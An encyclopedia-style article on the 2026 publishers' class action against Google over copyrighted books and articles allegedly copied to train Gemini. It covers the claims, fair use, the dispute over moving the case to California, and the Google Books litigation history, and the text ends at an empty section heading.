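# The 2026 publishers' class action against Google over books used to train Gemini

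## The lawsuit and the law it rests on

*Hachette Book Group v. Google LLC* is a copyright lawsuit about the text that Google used to build Gemini, its family of AI language models. Three publishers, the novelist Scott Turow and Turow's company S.C.R.I.B.E., Inc. filed it on 10 July 2026 in the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York. Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) accuses Google of copying millions of books and journal articles without permission, first to stockpile them and then many more times to train its models. It also accuses Google of removing the notices that identified who wrote and owned the works.

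The plaintiffs' accusation covers Gemini, a name Google gave to a model in December 2023, as well as LaMDA, PaLM and Bard, the earlier systems it descends from. Authors and artists had already sued Google in California in 2023 over AI training, and Google wants the New York suit moved there.

### Who is suing

Hachette publishes books for general readers through imprints that include Little, Brown and Company, Grand Central Publishing and Basic Books. The titles it cites in this case include Peter Brown's children's novel *The Wild Robot* and a guidebook to Glacier National Park. Cengage Learning publishes textbooks, among them N. Gregory Mankiw's *Principles of Economics* and James Stewart's *Calculus*, and sells students study aids and online platforms to go with them. Elsevier publishes scientific and medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *Cell*, and sells universities, hospitals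 and companies access to the articles through its ScienceDirect database.

Turow is a former practising lawyer best known for *Presumed Innocent*, and his books have sold more than 40 million copies. He is president of S.C.R.I.B.E., which is also a plaintiff because it owns the copyrights in all his published books.

Two months earlier, on 5 May 2026, the three publishers and Turow sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the same court (Holland & Knight, 2026). Macmillan and McGraw Hill were also plaintiffs in that suit but have not joined the one against Google. According to the Association of American Publishers' *Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Google*, the publishers first meant to pursue their claims against Google in the California case, but filed separately to preserve claims outside the class proposed there.

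### The four counts

Google runs three services to which publishers and authors supply complete works for a narrow purpose. Google Books lets people search the text of books and see short snippets, Google Play Books sells ebooks, and Google Scholar helps people find academic articles. The plaintiffs' case starts with these limited-purpose services, and they divide it into four counts:

1. Google copied works from Google Books and its other services to gather material for AI training.
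2. Google copied works again when it downloaded web scrapes, which are bulk copies of text taken automatically from many web pages, including pirate sites and pages behind paywalls.
3. Google made further copies while it developed and trained the Gemini models.
4. Google removed or altered copyright management information (CMI), the details in a work that identify its author, owner and copyright notice.

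The plaintiffs plead the first three as "separate and distinct acts of reproduction". They argue that copying a book from Google Play Books, or downloading it in a web scrape, infringes copyright whether or not Google trained a model on that copy. If they lose on the biggest issue and a court decides that training a model is lawful, they can still argue that Google had no right to make the copies it trained on. They can also still challenge the training if a court decides that Google held some copies lawfully.

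Google has reason to resist that division and describe everything as one activity, as its lawyers have already done in arguing about where the case belongs. In *Reply in Support of Request for Pre-Motion Conference*, a letter to the New York judge on Google's behalf, Nikolaides (2026) listed the plaintiffs' additional theories, including "works copied but not used to train" and the removal of CMI, and wrote that they all arise from "the same process of training the same generative AI models". He was arguing that the case overlaps with the California case, but the same description would help Google on the merits, because a court that sees one process is more likely to judge all the copying by its final purpose.

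All four counts concern acts that happened before a user entered a prompt, and none treats Gemini's output as an infringement. The plaintiffs describe that output at length, including summaries and near-verbatim passages, as evidence of copying and harm.

### Language models and the value of books

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers split an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model predicts the next token in passage after passage. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce errors. The trained model is a very large set of numbers rather than a collection of text files, although it can retain some passages closely enough to reproduce them. The copyright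 question arises because training requires a computer to copy the text into memory and convert it into tokens.

Books are good training material because they are edited and sustain a plot or an argument for hundreds of pages, as few web pages do. Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs quote internal Google documents to show that Google thought so too. According to one, training on public-domain books alone "resulted in lower performance on several benchmarks", which are standard tests of ability. Another describes a team "keen to get access to high volume/high quality books asap". The plaintiffs chose these fragments and give no dates for them, so the surrounding pages could change how they read. Even taken at face value, they don't prove that Google had no right to use copyrighted books, only that it wanted them.

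### What copyright protects

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but anyone may use the facts and ideas. A rival economist may explain supply and demand in new words but may not reprint Mankiw's chapter. The first three counts rest on the right of reproduction, one of several exclusive rights a copyright owner holds. Only the owner, or someone with the owner's permission, may make copies. A person can infringe that right without meaning to. Intent matters mainly because a court can award more money for deliberate infringement, which the plaintiffs accuse Google of.

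The fourth count, over the removal of copyright management information (CMI), falls under a separate statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The plaintiffs must show more than copying for this count. They must prove that Google removed the information intentionally and knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would aid or conceal infringement.

An author has a copyright as soon as the work is written down, with no paperwork. But the owner of an American work must register it with the US Copyright Office before suing over it, and the timing of registration affects what the owner can recover. The plaintiffs name seventeen books and articles as samples of what Google took, and say all of them are registered.

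Publishers can sue over books whose copyrights they do not own because US law treats the holder of an exclusive licence as the owner of the particular right licensed. An author commonly keeps the copyright and grants the publisher such a licence, for instance to reproduce and distribute the book in print and as an ebook. Turow's novel *Innocent* appears both on his own list of sample works and on Hachette's, presumably because S.C.R.I.B.E. owns the copyright while Hachette holds the right to publish.

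The parties may end up contesting who owns which rights. When Hachette and Cengage tried to enter the California case, Google questioned their ownership. According to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers Strike Back Against Google in Infringement Suit*, the two companies replied that they both own certain rights in the works at issue and that Google's "professed misunderstanding of ownership" showed why publishers needed to take part.

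### Fair use

Fair use is the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission, such as quoting a novel in a review. A defendant who relies on fair use has to prove that it applies. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), whether training on unlicensed works is fair use remains the central issue in dozens of pending cases against AI developers.

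Judges decide fair use by weighing four factors in section 107 of the Copyright Act. The first is the purpose and character of the use. Commercial gain counts against the copier, but transformative use counts in the copier's favour. A use is transformative if it adds a new purpose or character to the original. Google sells Gemini subscriptions, so it will need a strong argument that training is transformative. The second factor is the nature of the original. Courts protect fiction more firmly than factual writing, so Google may find it easier to defend copying an Elsevier article on liver tumours than a Turow thriller.

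The third factor is how much of the work the defendant took. The plaintiffs allege that Google took whole books, which usually hurts a defendant, though courts have accepted complete copying where the purpose required it. In 2015, for example, the federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan entire books so that people could search them. The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the original. The plaintiffs say that Google deprived them of sales and of licence fees that other AI companies pay, and that books written with Gemini now compete with theirs. No single factor decides the matter, and judges can weigh the four differently.

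The first count may not escape this uncertainty. Fair use exists to excuse copying that the owner did not allow, so a lack of permission cannot rule it out by itself. Cader (2026), writing for the book trade in *Publishers File Novel, Winnable AI Suit, Alleging Google Raided Google Books*, is therefore too confident when he argues that, if the facts hold up, taking files from Google's own services would be infringement "outside of any conceivable Fair Use defense". He has a point that the suit stands on new ground after dozens of imitative ones against AI companies, since rival developers had no such supply of publishers' files. The terms on which publishers handed over their files could still weigh heavily against Google, but the plaintiffs have not sued for breach of contract, so they will have to show why those terms matter under copyright law.

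### A proposed class and untested claims

In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people who have the same grievance. This case is still a proposed class action, because a judge must first certify the class by finding that its members' claims have enough in common for one case to resolve them fairly. Until then, only the five named plaintiffs' claims are before the court. If the judge certifies a class for money damages, its members will be notified and will be bound by the result unless they opt out. The class would include owners of registered books and journal articles that Google copied, and the plaintiffs put the number of works at "likely millions". They ask for money and an order to stop the infringement. They also want Google to identify the books it used to train its models and to destroy its infringing copies under the court's supervision.

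So far, all of this comes from a complaint, which is one side's account of events. The plaintiffs can survive an early motion to dismiss by alleging facts that would support a plausible claim if true, but to win they must prove that their account is more likely true than not. Google can challenge their evidence and present its own. Hachette Book Group and its co-plaintiffs claim personal knowledge only of matters concerning themselves. They make their allegations about Google "on information and belief", and they concede that they do not yet know every work Google copied or how many times.

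The plaintiffs know more than plaintiffs usually do at the start of a case, because they can quote Google's internal documents. According to Nikolaides, they took information about Google Books from discovery in the California case, the stage when each side must give the other evidence. He offered this as proof that the two cases overlap and did not say that the information was wrong.

Google has said little in public. It had not commented when The Next Web's *Publishers sue Google over Gemini AI training* reported the filing. In court, its lawyers have focused on the overlap with an older case in California. Four days after the New York suit began, Google (2026) told the California judge that the New York class would cover "the same claims at the center of" the older case, and it repeated the point in its August letter to the New York judge. In that letter, Google neither denied copying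 the books nor defended the copying as fair use.

Judge Loretta A. Preska heard argument on 8 October 2026 about moving the suit to California and reserved her decision, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026). As of that month, no court had ruled on whether the allegations are true or whether fair use would excuse the copying.

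## The earlier California case and the dispute over where to sue

The first such case against Google did not involve the publishers. On 11 July 2023, a group of writers and illustrators sued the company in the Northern District of California, the federal trial court that covers Silicon Valley, for training AI models on their work without permission. The court later combined their suit with one that visual artists had brought over Google's image generator. Judge Eumi K. Lee oversees the combined case, *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, which is a proposed class action like the one in New York.

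By Google's count, the authors and artists filed six complaints and faced several motions to dismiss in two and a half years. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that Judge Lee narrowed the case in September 2025. She dismissed the claims over ten models other than Gemini because the plaintiffs had not connected their own works to those models. She also dismissed every claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company, but left the claims over Gemini in place. That ruling could matter to the New York plaintiffs wherever their case is heard, because they treat Google's successive models as one family. A judge who follows Judge Lee may ask them to link their books to each model separately.

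In October 2025, the two sides reported in a joint letter in *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) that they were deadlocked over whether Google had to produce certain datasets and confirm that it had used them. They had until 13 February 2026 to finish gathering evidence.

### A late request to join

Hachette and Cengage asked to intervene in the California case about four weeks before that deadline. Intervening means joining someone else's lawsuit as a party because its outcome could affect one's own rights. According to Insurance Journal, they offered ten sample works, by authors including Turow and the novelist N. K. Jemisin, and sought damages for a class of authors and publishers.

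Google urged Judge Lee to refuse. It argued that the publishers could have joined at any time since July 2023, including in March 2025, when Google served Hachette with a subpoena (Hershberger 2026, *Google Wishes Publishers Would "File Their Own Case" Instead of Joining Writers'*). If the publishers wanted to present their own evidence, Google wrote, "they can file their own case" (Hershberger 2026). In the same filing, Google said they should not be allowed to "hijack" the existing one (Weld 2026, *Google Says Publishers Shouldn't 'Hijack' AI Copyright Suit*).

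In their *Reply ISO Motion to Intervene* (2026), Cengage and Hachette explained their delay by arguing that authors had brought the case and framed it around authors, so publishers had little reason to step in until the court had to decide who belonged in the class. They pointed to *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an authors' class action that the AI company Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The judge in that case had asked whether publishers needed to take part, because the law allows only one award of statutory damages for each infringed work, however many people hold rights in it. An author and a publisher may therefore have to divide one award, and the publishers did not want authors alone to represent both. The authors suing Google supported the publishers' request to intervene.

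This is a fair reason for wanting to join the case, but a weaker one for waiting so long. The publishers' lawyers had cited the California case in filings in another court as early as January 2024. But the authors narrowed their proposed class when they asked the judge to certify it, and the publishers could see only a redacted version of the record, so they had some grounds for waiting to see whose rights the case would cover.

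To answer the charge of disruption, Cengage and Hachette also assured Judge Lee that their claims did not "go beyond Author Plaintiffs' core allegations". That statement helped them in February but was less helpful by August, when they wanted to show that their New York suit was different.

At a hearing on 20 February, Judge Lee said she was "a little bit troubled" that the publishers had left so much detail out of their written request. Their lawyer conceded that if she refused to certify a class, the case probably was not "the lane for publishers". She replied that the publishers seemed to be hedging their bets.

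*Google opposes Cengage Learning and Hachette Book Group's attempt to intervene late* (2026), a post on the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, had predicted a separate suit. It noted that Judge Lee had earlier refused to let the music publisher Concord add a piracy claim to its case against Anthropic because the request came too late, and that Concord had then filed the claim as a new lawsuit. Hachette and Cengage filed their own suit without waiting for a ruling on their attempt to intervene.

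### The New York filing and Judge Lee's criticism

Hachette and Cengage's request was still undecided nearly five months after the hearing, when they and their co-plaintiffs filed the New York suit on 10 July 2026. The two publishers then asked Judge Lee for permission to withdraw the request.

The filing date supports the publishers' stated reason for suing separately, which was to preserve claims outside the proposed California class. A copyright owner generally has three years to sue after learning of an infringement. Courts pause that period for people inside a proposed class, but only for the claims that the class action covers. The publishers filed one day before the third anniversary of the California suit, so their lawyers may have wanted to prevent an argument that the three years began with news of that suit.

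In its 14 July response, Google called the abandoned request "gamesmanship" and asked Judge Lee to make the publishers and their lawyers pay Google's costs of opposing it. Google said the request had forced her to postpone the class certification hearing, and that the publishers had now shown the request was never needed. Google also accused their lawyers of trying to get a share of the fees. It cited Judge William Alsup's criticism of the same lawyers for working their way into the *Bartz* case without his appointment and then asking for payment. The publishers say their participation in *Bartz* was crucial to preparing for trial and reaching the settlement.

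In August, Judge Lee let the publishers withdraw and refused to award Google its attorney's fees, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee denies attorneys' fee to Google after Cengage, Hachette withdraw motion*. But she objected that the publishers had filed their new case "3,000 miles away", a tactic she expected to duplicate effort and waste the courts' time. Only the New York court, where Judge Loretta A. Preska has the case, can transfer it to California.

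Google had invited the publishers to sue on their own, so it can hardly complain that they did. Its real objection is that they sued in New York. The two positions are compatible if Google always expected a separate suit in California.

### How a judge decides whether to move a case

A plaintiff normally chooses the court, but a defendant can ask to transfer the case even when that choice was lawful. Under section 1404(a) of title 28 of the US Code, a federal judge may transfer a case to another district where the plaintiff could have brought it, "for the convenience of parties and witnesses" and "in the interest of justice". The publishers could have sued in California because Google has its headquarters in Mountain View.

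The judge has wide discretion over the rest. She can consider the plaintiffs' choice of court, where the witnesses and documents are, and how each place is connected to the dispute. A transfer should also reduce the total inconvenience. In a case against the website CaringBridge, the US District Court for the Northern District of California warned that a transfer may be wrong if it would "merely shift" the burden from one side to the other.

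Courts do not always grant these motions when a California technology company files them. Berntsen and Wang (2026), in *D. Mass. Patent Litigation Update*, describe a patent suit against Meta in Massachusetts. The judge refused to move the case to Northern California because Meta had not overcome the strong presumption in favour of the plaintiff's choice of court. These companies also sometimes ask to move a case out of California. Judge Orrick (2023), in *Freeman v. Apple, Inc*, granted Apple's request to move a copyright suit from Northern California to New York.

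Courts weigh a request to transfer a case differently when the parties have agreed to a forum-selection clause, which sets in advance where they will bring any lawsuit. internetcases' *New Jersey court sends OKLegal.com suit against Meta to California* describes a March 2026 decision in which the plaintiff had accepted Instagram's terms of use, which required suits to be brought in California. The New Jersey court enforced the clause because the plaintiff could not show that the public interest weighed overwhelmingly against a transfer.

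Google also relies on the first-filed rule, which judges developed to stop two federal courts from doing the same work and reaching conflicting results. When two suits overlap substantially, the court hearing the later suit presumes that the earlier one should take priority. If the rule applies, the publishers would have to show why their case should stay in New York despite the older suit. Otherwise, Google would have to show why the publishers should lose their choice of court.

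### The arguments before Judge Preska

On 4 August, Google wrote to Judge Preska in New York asking for a conference about its planned motion to transfer the case. The publishers opposed it, and Google's lawyer Eric Nikolaides replied on 10 August.

The parties disagree most about how far the two cases overlap. Nikolaides argued that the publishers and their authors already belong to the proposed class in California, and that the New York suit covers works that Steven Almond, a named plaintiff in California, is already suing over. The publishers answered that some of their claims fall outside that class, such as those over journal articles and over books that Google copied but never used for training. Nikolaides replied that a later suit can be broader than an earlier one and still overlap enough for the first-filed rule to apply.

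Google is probably right on that narrow point. The publishers' claim about copying during training is close to the authors' claim, and Cengage and Hachette told Judge Lee so when they wanted to join the authors' case. Their claim over books that Google stockpiled without training on them is more distinct, but the rule does not require the suits to match.

Google's position is also awkward. It wants Judge Lee to refuse to certify the California class, and Publishers Weekly reported that it had specifically objected to including publishers. In July, Google told Judge Lee that the New York suit proved copyright owners could sue for themselves. A month later, before Judge Preska, it cited the publishers' membership of the proposed California class as a reason to move the New York suit. Both arguments can work for now because courts apply the first-filed rule to the cases as they stand. But if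 Judge Lee rules for Google on certification, the California case could shrink to the claims of a few authors and artists, and much of the overlap would disappear.

The publishers argue for New York in their complaint. Hachette Book Group and the others say the city has been the centre of American publishing for more than two centuries and that they lost sales and licensing income there. They say Google has about 14,000 employees in three Manhattan offices, including senior AI researchers and scientists who work on Gemini. They also point out that Google has chosen to file its own lawsuits in the same court, including one about Gemini that it filed a month before theirs.

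These facts make New York a reasonable place to sue, but they do less to show that it is the better one. Only Hachette and Elsevier have their headquarters there. Cengage has its main office in Kentucky, and Turow lives in Florida, where his company is also based. Nikolaides cited legal authority that a plaintiff's choice deserves less weight when the plaintiff lives elsewhere or wants to represent a widely scattered class. He also wrote that the publishers did not dispute that the most relevant engineers and training records were in California. The list of Manhattan job titles shows that Google does AI work in New York, but not that the people who gathered the books worked there. A former New York executive who managed partnerships with publishers could be a useful witness on licensing.

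Google's most practical argument is that moving the case to California would make it easier to reuse work already done there. Its lawyers have spent more than eighteen months exchanging evidence in that court, which has rules to protect confidential documents and a record of sworn testimony. But the move could save less work than Google implies, since lawyers can share electronic documents between courts and the publishers will need new evidence for the claims that go beyond training. Judge Preska could also keep the case and ask the parties to coordinate with the California case.

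Nikolaides overreached when he treated the publishers' statement that the convenience factors "favor this District or are neutral" as an admission that the balance was even. If some factors favour New York and the others favour neither place, the balance favours New York. An even balance would favour California under the first-filed rule.

His stronger argument relied on the publishers' own statements. When Hachette and Cengage tried to join the California case, they told Judge Lee that a substantial part of the events behind their claims had happened in her district. In the New York complaint, they say the same about New York. Both statements can be true, since the law allows more than one suitable district, but it is hard for the publishers to argue now that litigating in California would be a serious hardship.

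The contracts could matter more than any of this. According to Nikolaides, Google has agreements with named plaintiffs that require suits in California. He did not identify the agreements in his August reply or explain how they cover claims for copyright infringement. The publishers mentioned a licence with a New York clause, and he objected, fairly, that they had not identified it or said whether any plaintiff was a party to it. If the California clauses appear in the agreements under which publishers supplied their books to Google, the publishers would have to explain why those clauses do not bind them, since they rely on the same agreements to show that Google could use the files only for limited purposes.

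Both sides are arguing about law as well as travel and convenience. After a transfer, the receiving court applies its own interpretation of federal law, so a move would replace the New York appeals court's approach to fair use with that of its California counterpart. Nikolaides accused the publishers of "forum-shopping", or picking the court they thought most likely to favour them, but Google has just as much reason to prefer one court's law to another's.

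Judge Preska heard argument on 8 October and opened a telephone line so that the public could listen. According to PayAuthors, the court's entry records only that the argument took place and that she reserved decision. Since Google had asked for a conference about a motion it planned to make, she might call for full written arguments before ruling. As of late October 2026, there was no reported decision.

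### The same publishers' suit against Meta

The publishers had already lost a similar dispute by the time Judge Preska heard them. Their suit against Meta, filed in May in the same New York court, closely resembles the Google case. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Meta and Mark Zuckerberg, Elsevier and its co-plaintiffs also bring separate claims over web scrapes and copying during training. Instead of a claim about Google Books, they accuse Meta of torrenting works, or downloading them through a file-sharing network.

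Meta, like Google, already faced an authors' suit in Northern California, *Kadrey v. Meta*, which is before Judge Vince Chhabria. On 25 September, Judge P. Kevin Castel sent the publishers' New York suit to California. According to PayAuthors' *Joint letter* (2026), a group of authors with a separate New York case, *Hobbs v. Meta*, then agreed to move their case too. They still thought there were strong reasons to stay in New York, but accepted the move "for reasons of efficiency".

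After the case moved to California, the publishers themselves asked for it to be assigned to Judge Chhabria, and Meta agreed. On 22 October he ruled that their suit was related to *Kadrey*. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related to Kadrey* (2026) explains that such a finding in that district ordinarily sends a case to the judge who has the oldest related one. It does not merge the lawsuits. Six days after that ruling, he found *Hobbs* and two other authors' suits related as well, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026). He has set the first Meta trial for 3 May 2027.

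Judge Castel's decision does not bind Judge Preska, who sits in the same court. But it makes a transfer in the Google case more likely, because the plaintiffs are largely the same and much of the complaint is too. Google can also point out that two of these publishers first tried to sue it in California. The publishers can respond that their claims over Google Books raise questions specific to Google, and that Google has a large AI group in Manhattan.

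If Judge Preska transfers the case to California, it will probably go to Judge Lee under the same local practice. The publishers would then be back before a judge who has criticised them for leaving, but they would have their own complaint and would not have to take over a case that authors had spent three years building.

### Textbook authors want their own representatives

A transfer would also bring Cengage into the same court as textbook authors who do not trust publishers to represent them. On 28 September 2026, six authors and a company, Lion Den Inc., asked to intervene in the California case and lead a subclass of textbook authors, a smaller group with its own representatives and lawyers. They include Kenneth Saladin, an emeritus professor of biology who had tried to intervene in the publishers' suit against Meta. Judge Castel turned him down in June but left him free to try again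 when the court considered class certification, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Proposed-Intervenor Dr. Kenneth Saladin loses bid to intervene in Elsevier v. Meta* (2026) reported.

Much of the disagreement is about money. Publishers and authors both benefit if Google pays more, but they have opposing interests in how a shared award is divided. Authors Alliance's *Update Elsevier is suing Meta* (2026) quotes a proposed complaint in which textbook authors describe the *Bartz* settlement. They allege that a major educational publisher sent its authors a mass email saying that many should claim only their usual royalty rate, such as 10 per cent, of the proceeds. The publisher also allegedly warned them against seeking outside help and urged them to agree quickly. This is the authors' account, and a publisher could reply that the contract should govern how the money is divided. Even so, it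 gives textbook authors a reason to want their own lawyers when a settlement is possible.

According to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026), the lawyers who lead the California case object to sharing control, but not to the textbook authors filing their own complaint. They argue that the request is late, that the proposed class of book owners already includes textbook authors and that nobody has shown a real conflict. They suggest that Judge Lee either refuse the request for now or wait until 60 days after she decides on class certification.

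Google opposes the request altogether and calls it "too little, too late", much as it said of Hachette and Cengage in January. It also uses the request to argue that if textbook authors and their publishers disagree about who owns what and how to split the money, a court will have to examine ownership, licensing and damages one work at a time. Judge Lee is due to hear the textbook authors' motion on 6 January 2027.

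## Books supplied to Google Books, Play Books and Scholar

In Count I of the New York suit, the publishers allege that Google took books and articles it already had and copied them again, without permission, to build up a stock of text for its AI models. Publishers, authors and libraries had given Google the complete works so that people could search or buy them. The publishers did not bring this claim against Meta and could hardly bring it against any other AI developer.

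The claim by Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs depends on the allegation that Google made a second copy of text from its book services for its training material. They object to that copying whether or not Google went on to train a model with the text. They do not object to Google keeping a book on its servers, which it has to do to search or sell the book.

The plaintiffs give few details of how Google used the supplied books. They allege that Google trained "early iterations" of the Gemini models on them, which, as the plaintiffs define the models, could include LaMDA from 2021. They do not say when Google took the files or how many came from each service, and they do not connect any of their seventeen sample works to a particular service. Judge Lee has already dismissed claims in California because the authors had not connected their works to particular models, so Google may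 well raise a similar objection here.

Discovery could show which ebooks publishers gave Google to sell, since Google presumably knows this. Finding out which of those ebooks it used to train Gemini may be harder. At a hearing in February, Google's lawyer David Kramer said the company had kept no lists of the individual works used in training, according to Courthouse News Service's *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI* (2026).

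### How the works reach Google

Google Books gets its books from publishers and libraries. Publishers that join its partner programme, first called Google Print, supply titles and agree to let readers preview part of each one. Google soon wanted more books than publishers would send, so it turned to libraries, which held millions of volumes (Publishers Weekly, 2005). It borrowed the books, scanned every page and used software to turn the images into searchable text. In return, it gave the libraries digital copies. Copyright owners could opt out, but Google did not ask their permission first.

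For a copyrighted book scanned from a library, Google Books shows basic details, such as the title and author, and a few snippets around the search term. A participating publisher can let readers preview whole pages. Google shows the complete book if its copyright has expired.

Publishers give Google complete ebooks to sell in its Google Play Books shop, and they share the revenue with Google. These files would be attractive to anyone training a language model because they contain the publisher's own text, without the errors software makes when reading scanned pages. In the internal document about the AI team's wish for books, the writer added that "format is critical". That may refer to the same advantage, although the plaintiffs do not say which format the team wanted.

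Google Scholar indexes academic articles. Google's automated crawler collects the full text from publishers' sites, and publishers can let it read articles that other visitors would have to pay for. A researcher who searches Scholar sees the title, a few lines of text and a link to a site where the article is lawfully available. Publishers have a reason to agree because Scholar brings them readers.

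Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs say Google had permission to make books searchable in Google Books, sell them in Play Books and run the search engine in Scholar, but not to train AI models. They call the permitted purpose "expressly limited", but quote no clause from any agreement that limits it. Their complaint therefore does not show whether the agreements mention machine learning or have general wording that might cover it.

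Their description also doesn't fit the library scans well. Google never had the copyright owners' permission to scan those books for search or any other purpose, and it kept the scans because it won a lawsuit.

### The fight over the scans

Google announced the library project in December 2004. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued Google in New York in September 2005, and five large publishers sued a month later. None of those publishers is a plaintiff in the new suit, but Turow was president of the Authors Guild from 2010 to 2014, while its suit over the scans was still in court.

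In October 2008, the parties agreed to settle for $125 million. According to Encyclopedia.pub, $45 million would have gone to the owners of copyrights that Google had allegedly infringed, and $34.5 million to a new registry that would collect money from Google and pay it to rightsholders. The remaining $45.5 million was for legal fees. In exchange, the authors and publishers would have given up their claims against Google and the libraries, and Google could have sold libraries subscriptions to the collection.

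The settlement also gave Google the right to make "non-display uses" of the scans, meaning uses that do not show a book's text to the public, such as indexing and internal research and development. If the settlement had taken effect, Google would now have a contractual argument for training on many of its library scans, at least while a model stayed inside the company.

The Google Books settlement never took effect because Judge Denny Chin refused to approve it in March 2011. He reasoned that the lawsuit was about scanning books and showing snippets, but the settlement would have let Google exploit entire books without the copyright owners' permission. He said it would also have rewarded Google for copying first by giving it a large advantage over its competitors. He suggested that many of the objections would disappear if the settlement covered only owners who opted in. The publishers now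 make a similar complaint about competition. They say Google's book services gave it a large collection of books that none of its AI rivals could reach.

The five publishers reached their own settlement with Google in 2012. *Google Books Litigation Update* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2013) explained that Google would give publishers a digital copy of the books it scanned, let readers see 20 per cent online and sell the complete text through Google Play. The law professor James Grimmelmann said the terms sounded "indistinguishable from the terms Google has offered to its print partners". Google may therefore have scanned a book without permission and later received its publisher's permission to sell it, so a court may have to ask which copy Google used for AI.

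The authors continued their lawsuit, and after a dispute in 2013 over whether they could sue as a class, Judge Chin ruled that the scanning was fair use. The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, agreed in October 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### What the appeals court decided in 2015

Judge Pierre Leval, who introduced the idea of transformative use in a 1990 law review article, wrote the opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google*. He began with the purpose of the copying. Google copied books so that people could find out which ones contained a word or phrase. The court found this purpose highly transformative because a reader cannot learn from any single book which of millions of others contain that word or phrase.

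Snippets needed a separate justification because they show the author's own words. The court accepted them because a list of titles would often mislead readers. In its example, a reader interested in Einstein's theories finds a book that mentions Einstein 39 times, and a snippet can show that Einstein is the name of the author's cat.

Importantly, nobody could use snippets to read the book. Each snippet was about an eighth of a page, and repeating a search always produced the same few. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries or cookbooks, where a short extract may be all the reader wants. Even after weeks of searching, people working for the authors recovered no more than 16 per cent of a book, in scattered pieces.

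Google had copied every book in full, which would normally count against it. The court accepted this because Google could not reliably tell a reader whether a word appeared in a book without copying the whole book. It also held that Google's profit motive did not defeat such a strong transformative purpose.

The court found that snippets did no significant harm to the market for the authors' protected expression, though it accepted that authors would lose some sales. It gave the example of a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds it in a snippet and no longer needs the biography. The author loses a sale, but copyright does not give the author control over that fact.

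### Does the ruling cover anything else?

Hachette Book Group and its co-plaintiffs argue that, under this decision, the copying was fair "only because" Google did it to provide search and snippets, and that Google Books remains legal on the premise that Google provides a free searchable index "and nothing else".

The publishers are right that the court did not approve training, because nobody asked it to. A court decides whether the use before it is fair, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. Google therefore cannot argue that because it lawfully scanned a book for a search engine, everything it later does with the scan is lawful too.

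The court also discussed Google's ngram tool, which charts how often a word or phrase appears in books from different periods. Pasha Law, a law firm that wrote about the decision, mentions the tool as part of the argument that Google was doing far more than copying and displaying pages. The tool analyses the whole collection to produce facts about language, and its users are not looking for a book and see no snippets. Google can argue that training is a more ambitious version of the same thing, because a model also learns how people use words by processing an enormous number of books.

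The publishers have a good reply because a language model produces prose, while the ngram tool produces graphs that no one would read in place of a novel. They allege that Gemini produces summaries, imitations and passages of their books. The 2015 court relied heavily on the limits that stopped Google Books from becoming a substitute for books, so Google would have to show that Gemini has limits that work as well, or that it does not need them. Either side could win that argument under the 2015 opinion, which binds Judge Preska, though a judge in California could decline to follow it.

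The decision helps Google less with the files that publishers supplied. The authors in that case challenged library scans, so the court had no reason to decide what Google could do with an ebook that a publisher had given it to sell. The current plaintiffs' strongest evidence concerns those ebooks.

### What Google's staff wrote

In one internal document, someone at Google described using "Publisher Provided" copyrighted books for AI as "highly problematic for Google" and warned of "$10Bs-$100Bs in potential fines". In another, the writer said publishers were "likely to see LLM [large language model] training on their books as copyright infringement" and could sue Google or withdraw their content from Google Play Books.

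The plaintiffs also quote a list of issues that included "Restrictive licenses for certain partner Books content", publishers' sensitivity about training on their data, and "Heightened risk around fair use defenses". They quote Gemini's lead engineer, who allegedly explained why Google had not sought permission: "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess".

If a court finds that Google infringed the publishers' copyrights, these documents would help show that it did so deliberately. They would also make it hard for Google to argue that no one there had thought publishers might object. The documents about training data suggest that Google's models did worse without copyrighted books, which may be why it took the risk.

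Still, the warning does not prove that Google trained on publishers' ebooks. The writer may have listed the risks to argue against doing so, and the plaintiffs do not quote anyone approving the idea. They also do not explain how the writer reached the figure for "fines", a loose term for what a copyright owner can win in court. The engineer's remark is closer to an admission because it describes what Google does. But he could have meant that Google believed it already had the rights it needed, and the quotation does not identify the data.

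The quoted risk assessments are also narrower than the claim, since none of them mentions library scans or Google Scholar. The plaintiffs connect all three assessments to Google Play Books, but only the quoted text about withdrawing content names it. "Publisher Provided" and "partner Books content" could both describe files that came from publishers.

That leaves the plaintiffs in unequal positions. Hachette, Cengage and Turow can point to documents about publishers' books. Elsevier's five sample works are all journal articles, so its case on Count I depends mainly on Scholar. The plaintiffs allege that Google copied works from "all these scope-limited programs", but so far Elsevier has little besides that allegation to connect Scholar with AI training.

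The plaintiffs also say copyright owners told Google that it could not use works from these programmes for anything else, including training. This could matter if a contract is unclear, because it would show that Google knew how the owners understood it. But the plaintiffs do not say who told Google this, or whether Google had already copied the books by then.

### How the documents came out

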